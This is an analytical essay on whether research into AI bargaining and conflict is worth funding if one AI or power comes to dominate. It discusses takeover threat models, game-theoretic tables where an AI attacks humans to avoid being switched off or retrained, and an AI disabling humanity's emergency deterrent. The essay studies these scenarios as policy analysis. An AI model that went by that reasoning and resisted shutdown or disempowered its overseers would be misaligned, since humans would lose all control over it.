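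Surrogate goals are a less clear case. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* deals with agents that threaten others, either to extort something or as part of an escalating conflict. This description doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong, so the idea could protect a dominant AI from a weak extortionist. But the idea's early date doesn't show that anyone then thought it useful in a unipolar outcome. Baumann's 2018 *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that one side or the other may not know how attractive a target the surrogate is compared with the original goal. That problem could be worse for a weak actor facing a dominant AI, because it might know very little about that AI.

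The 2020 agenda also discusses acausal reasoning, in a separate part of the document from the concession about dominance, so proponents already knew of this use when they made the concession. The reasoning behind conflict during consolidation is older still, because it applies the commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995. The model of encounters with aliens dates from 2022, and Finnveden's discussion of the traits of misaligned AIs from 2024. These two uses may have been invented after the concession, but the dates don't prove it, since people may have had the ideas long before they published them.

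The charge is therefore false for acausal interactions and undecided for several of the other uses. Even where it is false, proponents might have adopted an old idea later because they needed a defence. The dates show when somebody first had the idea, which may be years before anyone gave it as a reason to fund conflict research.

An old idea can also be a weak reason to spend money now. Bostrom imagines an AI that could control 100 billion galaxies and puts a modest weight on the cookies. He calculates that it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to persuade 1 per cent of alien AIs to make one. (If each galaxy is worth the same to the AI, his formula seems to give 100 million.) He then supposes that the aliens capture 1 per cent of the gains from this trade, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 per cent of the influence within that group.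 That would leave a thousand galaxies for humanity, or a hundred with the lower figure. Either would be an enormous gain, but Bostrom chose the three percentages to show how much a little goodwill might achieve, and he had no evidence for any of them. The calculation also assumes that such trades work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk did early work on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the present name for Oesterheld's proposal. Its *Overview* of the topic lists research from as recently as 2025 but describes it as "not currently one of our research priorities". The Center may have good reasons for this, such as believing that other projects are more urgent. But a donor to the Center who wants to support acausal cooperation would have to believe that its work on other topics contributes indirectly.

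### Three questions for each use

A use's history matters less than how it answers three questions:

1. Does it need comparable powers on Earth at the time?
2. Could work done now change the outcome?
3. Would it justify the spending if it stood alone?

Asking about comparable powers helps to prevent double counting. The world could have several comparable powers for ten years and then only one. A funder may count a war during those ten years under either outcome, but not both. Suppose conflict research is worth 2 in a unipolar outcome, and 1.5 of this comes from preventing wars before one power wins. If the funder has already counted those wars under multipolar outcomes, only 0.5 is left, well short of the 1.4 needed in the earlier example at a 70 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome. A funder who counts such futures as multipolar should also lower their estimate of the chance of a unipolar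 outcome, which makes the research easier to justify on multipolar grounds alone.

Whether present work could change the outcome depends partly on today's methods. In 2026 researchers tried four ways of making a language-model agent respond to threats to burn money as it would respond to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning (further training) and scaffolding (extra software around the model) reproduced the intended behaviour more precisely than simple instructions did. Scaffolding performed best when the researchers also considered side effects on the agent's other abilities and behaviour. Developers can therefore give a current system something like a surrogate goal, but a dominant AI built years later might not keep it.

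One advocate of conflict research argues that every AI, aligned or not, would adopt good solutions once someone published them, because it would benefit from them. If that is true, a capable AI would also have a strong incentive to find the solutions itself. Research done now would then matter mainly if an AI could make an irreversible mistake before it found them.

Benefits add up, so a funder would be wrong to reject the research just because no single use justifies the spending. If the six uses were worth 0.4 each, they would be worth 2.4 together, which is above the threshold of 1.4. But the total is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and the same people tend to make all six. If their enthusiasm led them to double every figure, the true total would be 1.2, which is below the threshold.

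Considering each use separately also shows whether conflict research is the right way to pursue it. A funder convinced by Bostrom's argument might fund work on how to specify an AI's goals, and one worried about spite might fund studies of how training shapes a model's character. If the best project for a use has little to do with bargaining or threats, that use is a reason to fund that project instead of conflict research.

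## How likely and how complete a single dominant power would be

The more likely a single power is to dominate, the more the case for AI conflict research depends on its uses in that outcome. How well those uses can support the case depends on how complete the dominance would be.

### What would count as dominance

The dominant actor could be one AI system, one company, one state, or a bloc of states bound by treaty. A single AI system with one set of goals has no internal parties that could come into conflict. A company may face a government that tries to seize control of it, and a state contains competing factions and companies. A bloc contains several governments, perhaps with separate AI systems. If its members can leave and rearm, research on bargaining is about as useful inside the bloc as in a multipolar world. If they have handed their weapons to an AI that enforces the treaty against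 all of them, the bloc is close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

A lead can also be brief. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the main index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's competitors then caught up, and it did not come to dominate them. A lead becomes lasting dominance only if the leader stops others from catching up or uses the lead to gain an advantage they cannot copy.

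An AI could have lasting dominance over its rivals and still be vulnerable to harm. Around 2000 no country could match the United States in conventional war, but Russia and China could still have destroyed American cities. A dominant AI would be in a similar position until it had disarmed every nuclear state or could reliably defend against them, and until it could stop smaller groups from building biological weapons. Weaker actors could extort it only during that period.

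### When a leader would attack

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how one AI might defeat the others. They imagine AI systems that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. The first such system, the leader, can prepare an attack that permanently disables the second, the laggard, unless the laggard completes a defence first. Let *A* be the time an attack takes, *D* the time a defence takes and *L* the time by which the laggard trails. The attack succeeds if

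*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3, and the laggard is 15 days behind. The laggard finishes its defence on day 18 and survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat all three times as uncertain, and with these averages they calculate a 0.3 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome. If the attack averages 6 days, the defence 3 and the lag 60, the chance is close to 100 per cent. The result is sensitive to these averages. If the lag in the first example averages 27 days instead of 15, with the same spread, the chance rises to 50 per cent. At 40 days, it is above 99 per cent.

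The two philosophers suspect that attacks will often be faster than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. They reason from cybersecurity. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1 in 100 chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker uses. A defender with enough resources to find nearly every flaw is much safer.

A leader that could win may still decide not to attack. If it values victory at 100, leaving the laggard alone at 40 and a failed attack at 30, attacking is the better choice when the chance of success is above 1 in 7. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to −200, the chance must be above 80 per cent. The laggard will usually choose to defend, because it has little to lose. It will rarely attack, since the leader can strike first and the laggard's attack works only if *A* + *L* < *D*.

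Defence becomes more attractive when the systems don't know which of them is ahead, or when there are many of them. A leader that wants sole control must defeat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks. Even with an independent 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only about 33 per cent of the time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs do not bargain. They defend this with Fearon's point that the leader cannot credibly commit to peace, because it would still gain by attacking after any concession from the laggard. They accept that a multipolar outcome would be more likely if the leader had reasons to keep its promises, such as valuable trade. One aim of conflict research is to make such promises credible, so successful research could make a unipolar outcome less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would probably welcome that,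 since they tentatively consider several powers safer for humanity than one, provided that persistent conflict is rare.

Their model covers only contests between AI systems. They expect a war between an AI and humanity to look more like a conventional war, so an AI that had disabled every rival system could still face armed states.

### Dominance through growth

A country might come to dominate without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if AI made economic growth accelerate. An economy that can manufacture its own workers can turn extra output into extra labour, which produces still more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration, but if one happened, large economies could grow faster than small ones.

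If two economies of size 60 and 40 don't trade, and each has a growth rate proportional to its output, the smaller one will have reached only 100 by the time the larger one has grown tenfold, to 600. The larger economy's share of their combined output will have risen from 60 to 86 per cent. If both had grown at the same constant rate, its share would still be 60 per cent.

Trade makes this harder for any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would first need more than half of world output, which Davidson thinks is plausible for whichever country leads in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (He seems to multiply the ratio of American output to everyone else's,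 since eight times a quarter would be more than the whole.)

Davidson thinks the most serious obstacle is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by showing, say, German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would do so.

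He thinks the most likely route is a coalition of the United States and its allies that excludes authoritarian countries. But a coalition could split. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, and a single government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

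Davidson calls it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, or more than about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches human abilities, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI systems had first improved their own software very rapidly.

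A country could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so the country would keep its advantage even after others had copied its technology. Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, which could stop a country long before it claimed that much.

### How close the race is

Nobody is far ahead on public measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of language models. Its lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's news report *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July that OpenAI's o1 had held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

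These figures are for individual models, and a leading model is often replaced by another from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of the best reasoning models over time, OpenAI's o1 follows its o1-mini, and its o3-pro follows its o3. A company can therefore stay ahead for longer than any of its models. Still, the leading companies were very close in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. That difference is well within the margin of error. It equals about a week of progress, as the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

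Other competitors are months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, 29 May 2026) reported that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. Epoch AI also found, in a comparison that runs to at least December 2025, that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

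These lags are evidence against a unipolar outcome soon, but the index doesn't cover stronger models that companies may have but haven't released. It also doesn't measure who controls the chips, factories and weapons that would turn a better model into power.

### How automated research could widen the gap

A short lag is reassuring only while progress is slow enough that a few weeks don't matter. If AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times faster, and the nearest competitor stayed seven weeks behind, the gap would be almost 19 points. The gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the following April, is 11 points.

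In a similar example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a project needs nine months to take its AI from human level to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival passes the nine-month point. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, this acceleration matters only if it changes the time needed for attack or defence. But they concede that it could also matter if success depends on the two sides' relative capabilities, which seems more realistic.

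Automation could also make copying harder. If AI systems did nearly all the research, few people would know the important secrets, so spies and departing employees would have less to pass on. But a company that sells access to its AI lets competitors train on the AI's answers. Ideas can also spread through public announcements. According to Forethought, similar systems became much easier to build after OpenAI announced o1 with a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to work out its answers. Automation could therefore lengthen or shorten the lag, depending partly on how widely the leader chooses to sell its technology.

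### Whether dominance only seems natural

Some researchers suspect that people expect unipolar outcomes because central control is easier to imagine than a lasting balance of power, where one has to explain how the various parties keep one another in check. In the early 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000, unless something unforeseen happened, the world would have suffered a catastrophe or come under a single government. Neither happened, and the balance between rival nuclear powers lasted much longer than he expected.

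His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of unipolarity, but it doesn't show that every balance will last. The nuclear balance survived partly because nobody built a reliable defence against missiles, and AI might make one possible. Longer trends in the number of states are mixed. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states in 1648, and only a handful now cover the same territory, but the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193.

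The likelihood of a single dominant power also depends on the period considered. If there were a 10 per cent chance each decade that one power would gain control, the total chance would be 41 per cent after fifty years and 88 per cent after two hundred. These figures assume that the risk stays constant and that dominance never ends, although a power that spreads through space might break up. People who disagree about whether unipolarity is nearly inevitable or unlikely may simply be thinking of different periods.

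Detailed scenarios can correct for a lack of imagination, but they don't supply probabilities. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes eight futures, which the researchers revised after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Several actors develop AGI in four of the futures, and one actor does in the other four. This doesn't mean the two outcomes are equally likely, because the researchers chose futures that would have large effects, including unlikely ones.

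The scenarios are more useful for distinguishing who builds AGI from who ends up with power. When one actor builds it, the United States gains in "The New '90s" and China gains in "Authoritarian Advantage". Both countries and their rivals lose power in "The AGI Coup", and development stops in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". So a forecaster could be sure that one project will build AGI first and still doubt that any single power will dominate.

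### What probabilities the evidence allows

This evidence doesn't support a precise estimate. Estimates from about 20 to 80 per cent seem defensible for the chance that one AI, company, state or bloc gains power that nobody else can match, and keeps it for decades, after AI systems take over AI research. To go below 20 per cent, a forecaster would have to be confident that copying or deterrence can keep up with automated research. To go above 80 per cent, they would have to be confident that a leader will be able and willing to suppress every rival, even though leads now last only weeks. A range of 5 to 50 per cent seems reasonable for a true singleton because the condition is stricter, but that range is even more of a guess.

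At the low end of the wider range, the hedging argument hardly depends on the unipolar uses. With the earlier illustrative values, if the chance of unipolarity is 20 per cent, multipolar outcomes alone contribute 8, twice the best alternative's value of 4. If the chance is 80 per cent, they contribute only 2, and by the break-even formula the unipolar uses must be worth more than 2.5 to beat the alternative.

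The value of conflict research under a single dominant power depends on how complete the dominance is. Suppose the research is worth 3.5 if others can still harm the dominant power, and 1 if that power is a true singleton. If the 80 per cent chance of dominance consists of a 50 per cent chance of vulnerable dominance and a 30 per cent chance of a singleton, conflict research is worth 4.05 in total, slightly more than the alternative. If the chances are 20 and 60 per cent instead, it is worth only 3.3, less than the alternative.

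## Conflicts on Earth before and after one power dominates

Three of the six uses for AI conflict research in a unipolar world concern conflicts on Earth. Rivals may fight before one AI becomes dominant, people may have to bargain with it afterwards, and weaker actors may try to extort it.

### War before the gap widens

Rivals can go to war before one of them dominates, even if both know exactly how strong each side is. Suppose a leader and a laggard will divide a disputed prize worth 1 next year. If they fought today, the laggard would win with probability 0.4. By next year, the leader will have pulled ahead and the laggard's chance will have fallen to 0.05. A war would leave each side worse off by 0.1 whenever it happened.

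| | Value of war today | Value of war next year |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 |
| Leader | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |

Next year the leader could get 0.85 by fighting, so it will concede at most 0.15. It may concede nothing, since the laggard would only lose by fighting then. The laggard can expect 0.3 if it attacks today, so attacking is better than waiting. Yet both sides would prefer a peaceful settlement that gave the laggard between 0.3 and 0.5. A share of 0.4, for example, would leave each of them 0.1 better off than war. The leader would promise that share today, but next year it would have no reason to keep its word, so the laggard will attack unless the leader can make the promise binding now.

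In this model, if the laggard's chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, it attacks no matter how generous it expects the leader to be. Here its chance falls by 0.35 and the combined costs are 0.2. If war cost each side 0.2 instead, an attack today would be worth 0.2 to the laggard, and the leader would later concede up to 0.25. The laggard might then wait, but only if it trusted the leader to offer close to that maximum.

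Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including preventive wars and surprise attacks by a side that gains from striking first. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gave a general condition under which such shifts make costly conflict unavoidable and applied it to cases ranging from revolutions to international conflict.

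Greater openness would not prevent a war of this kind. In Powell's main historical example, Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it learned more. Research that helps AI systems reveal their strength or intentions would therefore do little for the laggard, which already knows that the leader will be far stronger next year. The laggard needs a way for the leader to make a promise that will still hold then.

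In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests two such promises. The rising side could commit not to become much stronger, or to compensate its rival for losing bargaining power. AI systems might be better than governments at making these commitments, because they could let the other side inspect copies of them and could build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. But early systems may not be able to do this in time, or may fear losing their lead while they try.

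Slowing the shift in power would help too. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, one of the philosophers behind the model of attack and defence, applies the theory of war to AI. He notes that rational rivals may be able to keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually, but that sudden jumps are more dangerous. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a jump. AI capabilities may also jump if a larger model unexpectedly acquires new skills or if AI systems start to improve themselves. Goldstein therefore proposes limits on how fast capabilities grow. Setting such limits is a task for regulators more than for researchers who study bargaining.

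In the example, the laggard has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so the world is still multipolar when the war starts. Suppose research lowers the chance of this war from 50 to 40 per cent. The war would destroy 0.2 of the prize, so the research saves 0.02 of the prize on average. This saving comes from the multipolar period, so a funder should not count it a second time if the leader later dominates.

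This use is therefore real, but it adds nothing for a funder who has already counted conflicts between comparable powers. It matters to someone who has classified possible futures only by how they end, and so has ignored the years before one power wins.

The saving could also be much larger than 0.02, because the model includes only the two sides' losses, and bystanders might lose far more. The two sides would be less likely to fight if they expected very heavy losses themselves. With losses of 0.4 each, the laggard would gain nothing by attacking today. Deliberate preventive war is therefore most likely when the attacker expects other people to bear much of the damage.

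### Reaching dominance by agreement

Developers could avoid the war by building one AI together, an option that Torges compares with building separate but compatible systems. In the example, instead of promising the laggard 0.4 of the prize next year, the leader would join the laggard in building a single system now that gives the laggard's goals a weight of 0.4. The leader would then have no later division of the prize to renege on, provided that neither side kept a secret project or could retrain the joint system alone. The outcome would be unipolar, but the parties would have reached it by bargaining.

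Making separate systems compatible would not solve this problem, because a leader that is about to pull ahead gains by leaving an agreement. In Torges's model, by contrast, the developers all want to coordinate and disagree only about the terms, so nobody gains by leaving an agreement once it is made.

Developers who built a joint system would still have to agree on what each would get. They might give their goals different weights in the system, or divide the shares in a joint company. Torges thinks today's developers may find this easier than more capable successors would, because they don't yet know which terms would favour them but do know that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone. Human negotiators may also care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning the largest share.

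In Torges's model, an agreement is easiest when one developer is clearly ahead, because the follower does best by adapting to whatever the leader has chosen. But Torges adds that such a leader may be about to gain a decisive advantage anyway. The leader would then have little reason to share control, and the follower might prefer to fight while it still could.

A joint project faces considerable practical obstacles. It has to combine the companies' staff and management, whereas companies that agree on a technical standard can go on working separately. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem. The countries behind CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collaborated mainly because none of them could afford the facilities alone. Torges expects strong reasons for a joint system if there are only a few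 private developers and they understand what is at stake, but is more pessimistic about other situations. Competing national projects might be especially reluctant to combine.

Researchers could usefully work on this now, because the negotiators would be today's companies and governments. They could study how to divide control, how to check that nobody is running a rival project, and how to prevent one partner from taking over. If they succeeded, they would improve a unipolar outcome. But an agreement is possible only while several developers have something to contribute, so this research too is useful only during the multipolar period.

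### What people could offer a dominant AI

People might also try to strike a deal with the AI itself. The most detailed model of such bargaining is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which treats humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes switching an AI off or retraining it to have different goals.

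| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace to war. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides into this position. An AI is its owner's property, so a company has good reason to replace a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has good reason to prevent that.

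They doubt that a right not to be switched off would help. Such a right benefits the AI at the expense of humans, who could withdraw it whenever that suited them. In one version of their model, humans respect the AI's basic rights but make it work mostly for them. The AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it attacks, so it obeys. If forced labour left it with 900, it would attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then trade, and the gains from years of trade might be worth more than victory. Each side would still want to attack if it expected the other to, so they would need to trust each other. Making many small deals might help them build that trust.

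This model requires humans to be a serious opponent, but it doesn't require several AIs. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI with human-level abilities will be the only one that matters, since its copies would share its goals and investors might stop funding competitors. A single AI facing a humanity of comparable strength is still a multipolar outcome.

The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but would take a great risk by trying. If the first AIs that people consider for rights can already overpower humanity reliably, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Goldstein sets the same limit on his analysis of war. He says that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people stepping on anthills, because a side loses less by fighting as it becomes vastly stronger.

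Some readers think AIs will soon pass that limit. In a discussion of the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one commenter disputed that AIs would have human-level power across a wide middle range of abilities. If AI moves through that range in a few months, people will have little time to build trade or trust. Another commenter thought that learning to negotiate with humans would be only a small part of an ant's problem of survival.

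Bargaining theory weakens gradually as the parties become less equal. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. War is worth 40 per cent to each, which leaves 20 per cent for them to share if they keep the peace. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 2 per cent, war would be worth about 97 per cent to the AI and 1 per cent to humans. Both sides would still prefer a settlement that gave humans between 1 and 3 per cent to war.

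Even 1 per cent of a vast economy could make everyone rich, if the AI honoured the settlement. But if the AI were certain to win a conflict without any losses, it would gain nothing from peace.

Unequal parties can also misjudge each other. If people wrongly believed that they had a 10 per cent chance of winning this war, they would value it at almost 10 per cent and refuse any offer the AI was willing to make. Goldstein expects mistakes like this because test scores don't measure an AI's chances in a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and people may continue to think of AIs as obedient tools. Better ways of measuring what AIs can do might therefore prevent a hopeless war against a much stronger AI.

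Goldstein's ideas for limiting a war that has begun depend more on the two sides being similar. Armies often spare the enemy's cities partly because the enemy could attack theirs. An AI may have no civilians or cities to lose, so Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the AI attacked that city. Both measures would restrain the AI only while people could seize the territory or destroy the clusters.

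People might still have their labour to bargain with. Suppose repairing a server would take the AI an hour of computing time, which would be worth 100 to it if used for its own goals. If it instead gave a person medicine it values at 10 in exchange for the repair, it would gain 90, even if it could do the repair better itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could remain worthwhile long after AIs had surpassed people at every task, because a very capable AI gives up more whenever it spends time on routine work.

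But if the energy and land that keep the worker alive could run the AI for two more hours, worth 200, the AI would do better without the worker. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade could fail this way, but reply that a powerful AI might end the energy shortage, for instance by helping to develop fusion power. Even then, people's labour would not protect them if the AI could build a robot that made repairs for less than a person needs to live on.

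People could also threaten to destroy things the AI needs, as retreating armies have burned their own crops to deny them to the enemy. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which would probably hurt AIs far more than people. The system could deter an AI even if it were unreliable. If the AI would gain 5 from an attack and lose 40 from crippled chip production, a 20 per cent chance that the system worked would mean an expected loss of 8, which is more than the gain. But people would have to build the system before the AI could stop them, and the AI would have a strong incentive to disable it. The AI's dominance would be incomplete until it had disabled the system, and people would then lose their leverage.

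People are therefore in much the same position as the laggard. They can get the best terms before the AI becomes dominant, and they need a promise that the AI will still keep afterwards. Research on binding commitments could help them get one, and so could changing the law early, since legal change tends to be slow. Most of this value arises while humans can still match the AI's power, though some remains if the AI dominates but is still vulnerable. Under a true singleton, people would have to rely on the AI's disposition to keep promises or to care about humans.

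Legal rights might also help one AI dominate sooner, because it could spend its income on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, require them to record how they use their computing power, and punish violations severely. They argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because without them moderately powerful AIs would almost certainly attack. That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs in their table, and they acknowledge that in some other models peace could be stable without new rights. If one of those models is more accurate, granting rights might strengthen an AI that was not going to attack.

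The dominant power might also be a group of people with an obedient AI. Everyone else would have to bargain with them, and would face the same difficulty once the group no longer needed their work or feared their weapons.

### Threats against a dominant power

A small group with an engineered virus could threaten millions of people whom the dominant AI's overseers want to protect. A defeated state might have hidden a few nuclear weapons. Neither would be as powerful as the dominant AI, so using conflict research to deal with these threats doesn't require assuming that several powers are comparably strong.

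An AI that always gave in to threats would avoid having them carried out, but others could exploit it. Torges rejects a policy of accepting every proposal for this reason, and because it would put a developer at a disadvantage against its competitors. A dominant AI has no competitor to fear, but always giving in would still attract extortionists. Suppose the AI loses 5 each time it gives in, and a reputation for giving in attracts twenty extortionists, for a total loss of 100. If the AI is known to refuse, perhaps only one extortionist tries, and carries out a threat that does 100 in harm half the time. The expected loss is then 50, so refusing is better.

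If the threat would do harm worth 1,000, the expected loss from refusing is 500, and giving in is better. Refusal is therefore most useful against frequent threats of limited harm and much riskier against rare threats of catastrophe, which most worry researchers who focus on s-risks. Refusal also deters only people who have heard of the policy and believe it.

A surrogate goal could reduce the harm if the AI refuses a demand and the threat is carried out. In Clifton's example, the harmless target is a simulation of clouds. But a group whose only weapon is a virus may have no computers to run one. The AI would need a surrogate that this group could threaten as easily as it threatens people, such as the release of a harmless microbe. The group would also have to believe that the AI cared as much about the microbe as about millions of lives, probably without being able to inspect the AI. A group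 that wanted to kill people for its own reasons would release the virus anyway.

Surrogate goals work better against extortionists who have not yet chosen what to threaten. A rogue AI with stolen computing power might be able to simulate clouds as easily as suffering minds. If the dominant AI had a surrogate goal of preventing simulated clouds, a rogue AI that only wanted leverage might threaten to simulate those instead, which would be harmless. The dominant AI might still give in.

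A dominant AI would need neither surrogate goals nor a policy of refusal if it could block every attack or remove every weapon. It might choose disarmament for a reason Powell describes in states, which may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than eliminating the threat. If protection against extortion costs the AI 2 units a year and disarming everyone costs 30 units once, disarmament becomes cheaper after fifteen years. An AI that planned for centuries would probably choose disarmament, unless its overseers objected to the surveillance and force required. Some would, and an AI that let others keep their weapons might remain open to extortion for a long time.

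Disarmament would be dangerous. An actor about to lose its last weapon will soon have no leverage, so it may use the weapon or demand concessions while it still can. Powell finds that the same mechanism can cause war when two sides bargain over something that affects their future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. The dominant AI could offer generous treatment in return for the weapons, but nobody could enforce the offer afterwards. Research on credible promises would therefore be useful until the last weapon was gone, even though the parties are very unequal.

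Resistance to extortion is not always desirable. An AI that never gave in to threats could protect compassionate overseers from terrorists. But the emergency system for crippling chip production is also a threat by a weaker actor against a stronger one. If the AI were misaligned, its resistance to threats would make this system, humanity's last means of deterrence, useless. Developers would want the trait only in an AI they had successfully aligned, and they might not know whether they had.

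Work done now could still make some difference, since developers can already test how AI systems respond to threats and could discourage a system from adopting rash policies before it becomes powerful. But if the main danger comes from small groups with viruses or stolen warheads, better disease surveillance and tighter control of weapons would probably prevent more harm than conflict research, and they would help whether or not one power came to dominate. The strongest case for conflict research here concerns threats by other AI systems, and it holds only if the dominant AI can't find or stop them.

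The table applies the three questions for each unipolar use to these conflicts.

| Unipolar use | Does it need comparable powers on Earth? | Could work done now change the outcome? | Would it justify the spending alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict during consolidation | Yes, when the war starts | Yes, if rivals can bind themselves or agree on a joint system before the gap widens | Possibly, but the value belongs to the multipolar period |
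| Bargaining between humans and the dominant AI | No, but people need leverage, and they have most of it before the AI dominates | Perhaps, through early promises, legal changes and better measurement of AI abilities | Probably not under a singleton; perhaps if the AI stays vulnerable for a long time |
| Extortion by weaker actors | No, but they need a weapon that the AI cannot neutralise | Somewhat, though ordinary defences may achieve more | Probably not, unless other AI systems can go on making catastrophic threats |

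## Whether the work could be left to the dominant AI itself

A dominant AI that still has to handle extortionists or bargain with people may be able to work out for itself how to do so. It would be more capable than today's researchers, and without rivals it would not have to rush. If deferral (leaving bargaining problems for more capable AI systems to solve later) is safe, research done now saves very little time. For example, if a dominant AI does research a hundred times as fast as people, ten years of human work on bargaining would save it about five weeks.

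An even more optimistic idea is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AIs. Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, named this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis."

The hypothesis is less comforting if there is only one such AI, because the other parties on Earth would then be people, who could not inspect the AI's workings or easily check its promises. The hypothesis is also about what an AI can do, which the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes from what it tends to do. For example, an AI could be an excellent negotiator and still be vengeful.

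### Five reasons to start early

In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk accepted that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, and that people with aligned superhuman assistants will be better placed to improve AI cooperation than people are now. It still gave five reasons for starting early:

1. Alignment may fail at an early stage, so people may never have aligned superhuman systems to help them.
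2. Early aligned systems will face a bargaining problem when they design their successors, and could lock in behaviour that prevents good bargaining later.
3. The plan of using modest AI systems to align stronger ones, step by step, may not work.
4. Later systems may face such fast-moving competition that they have little time to solve problems of cooperation.
5. Knowing the limits of cooperation would help people choose a strategy now.

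The argument from competition largely stops applying once one AI dominates. An extortionist could still set the AI a deadline, and its overseers could be impatient, but neither is like a race where every delay helps a rival. Competition may well leave developers no time before one AI wins, but the resulting harm, like the harm from preventive war, occurs in the multipolar period.

The possibility that alignment fails early remains a strong reason not to leave the work to the dominant AI. An AI that doesn't care what people want has no reason to remove the traits that make it dangerous to them, and once it dominates, nobody can force it to. But this reason supports only some kinds of research. The Center wanted even misaligned systems to avoid the worst outcomes, and gave threats made to gain something and a preference for causing suffering as two examples of what could cause them. A dominant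 AI gains little by threatening people it can already overpower, so the preference for causing suffering is the main concern. Research on verifying treaties would be wasted on such an AI, because it could solve that problem itself if it ever needed to.

The argument about successors is weaker with only one AI. Several early AIs that wanted to build a joint successor would have to agree on its goals, whereas a lone AI has only its overseers to consult. The AI could still cause lock-in by building a successor that handles threats badly and that it can't later change. But since nobody is rushing it, it could test the successor for years and keep the power to switch it off. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the AI soon sends copies of itself to other stars, where it can no longer correct them.

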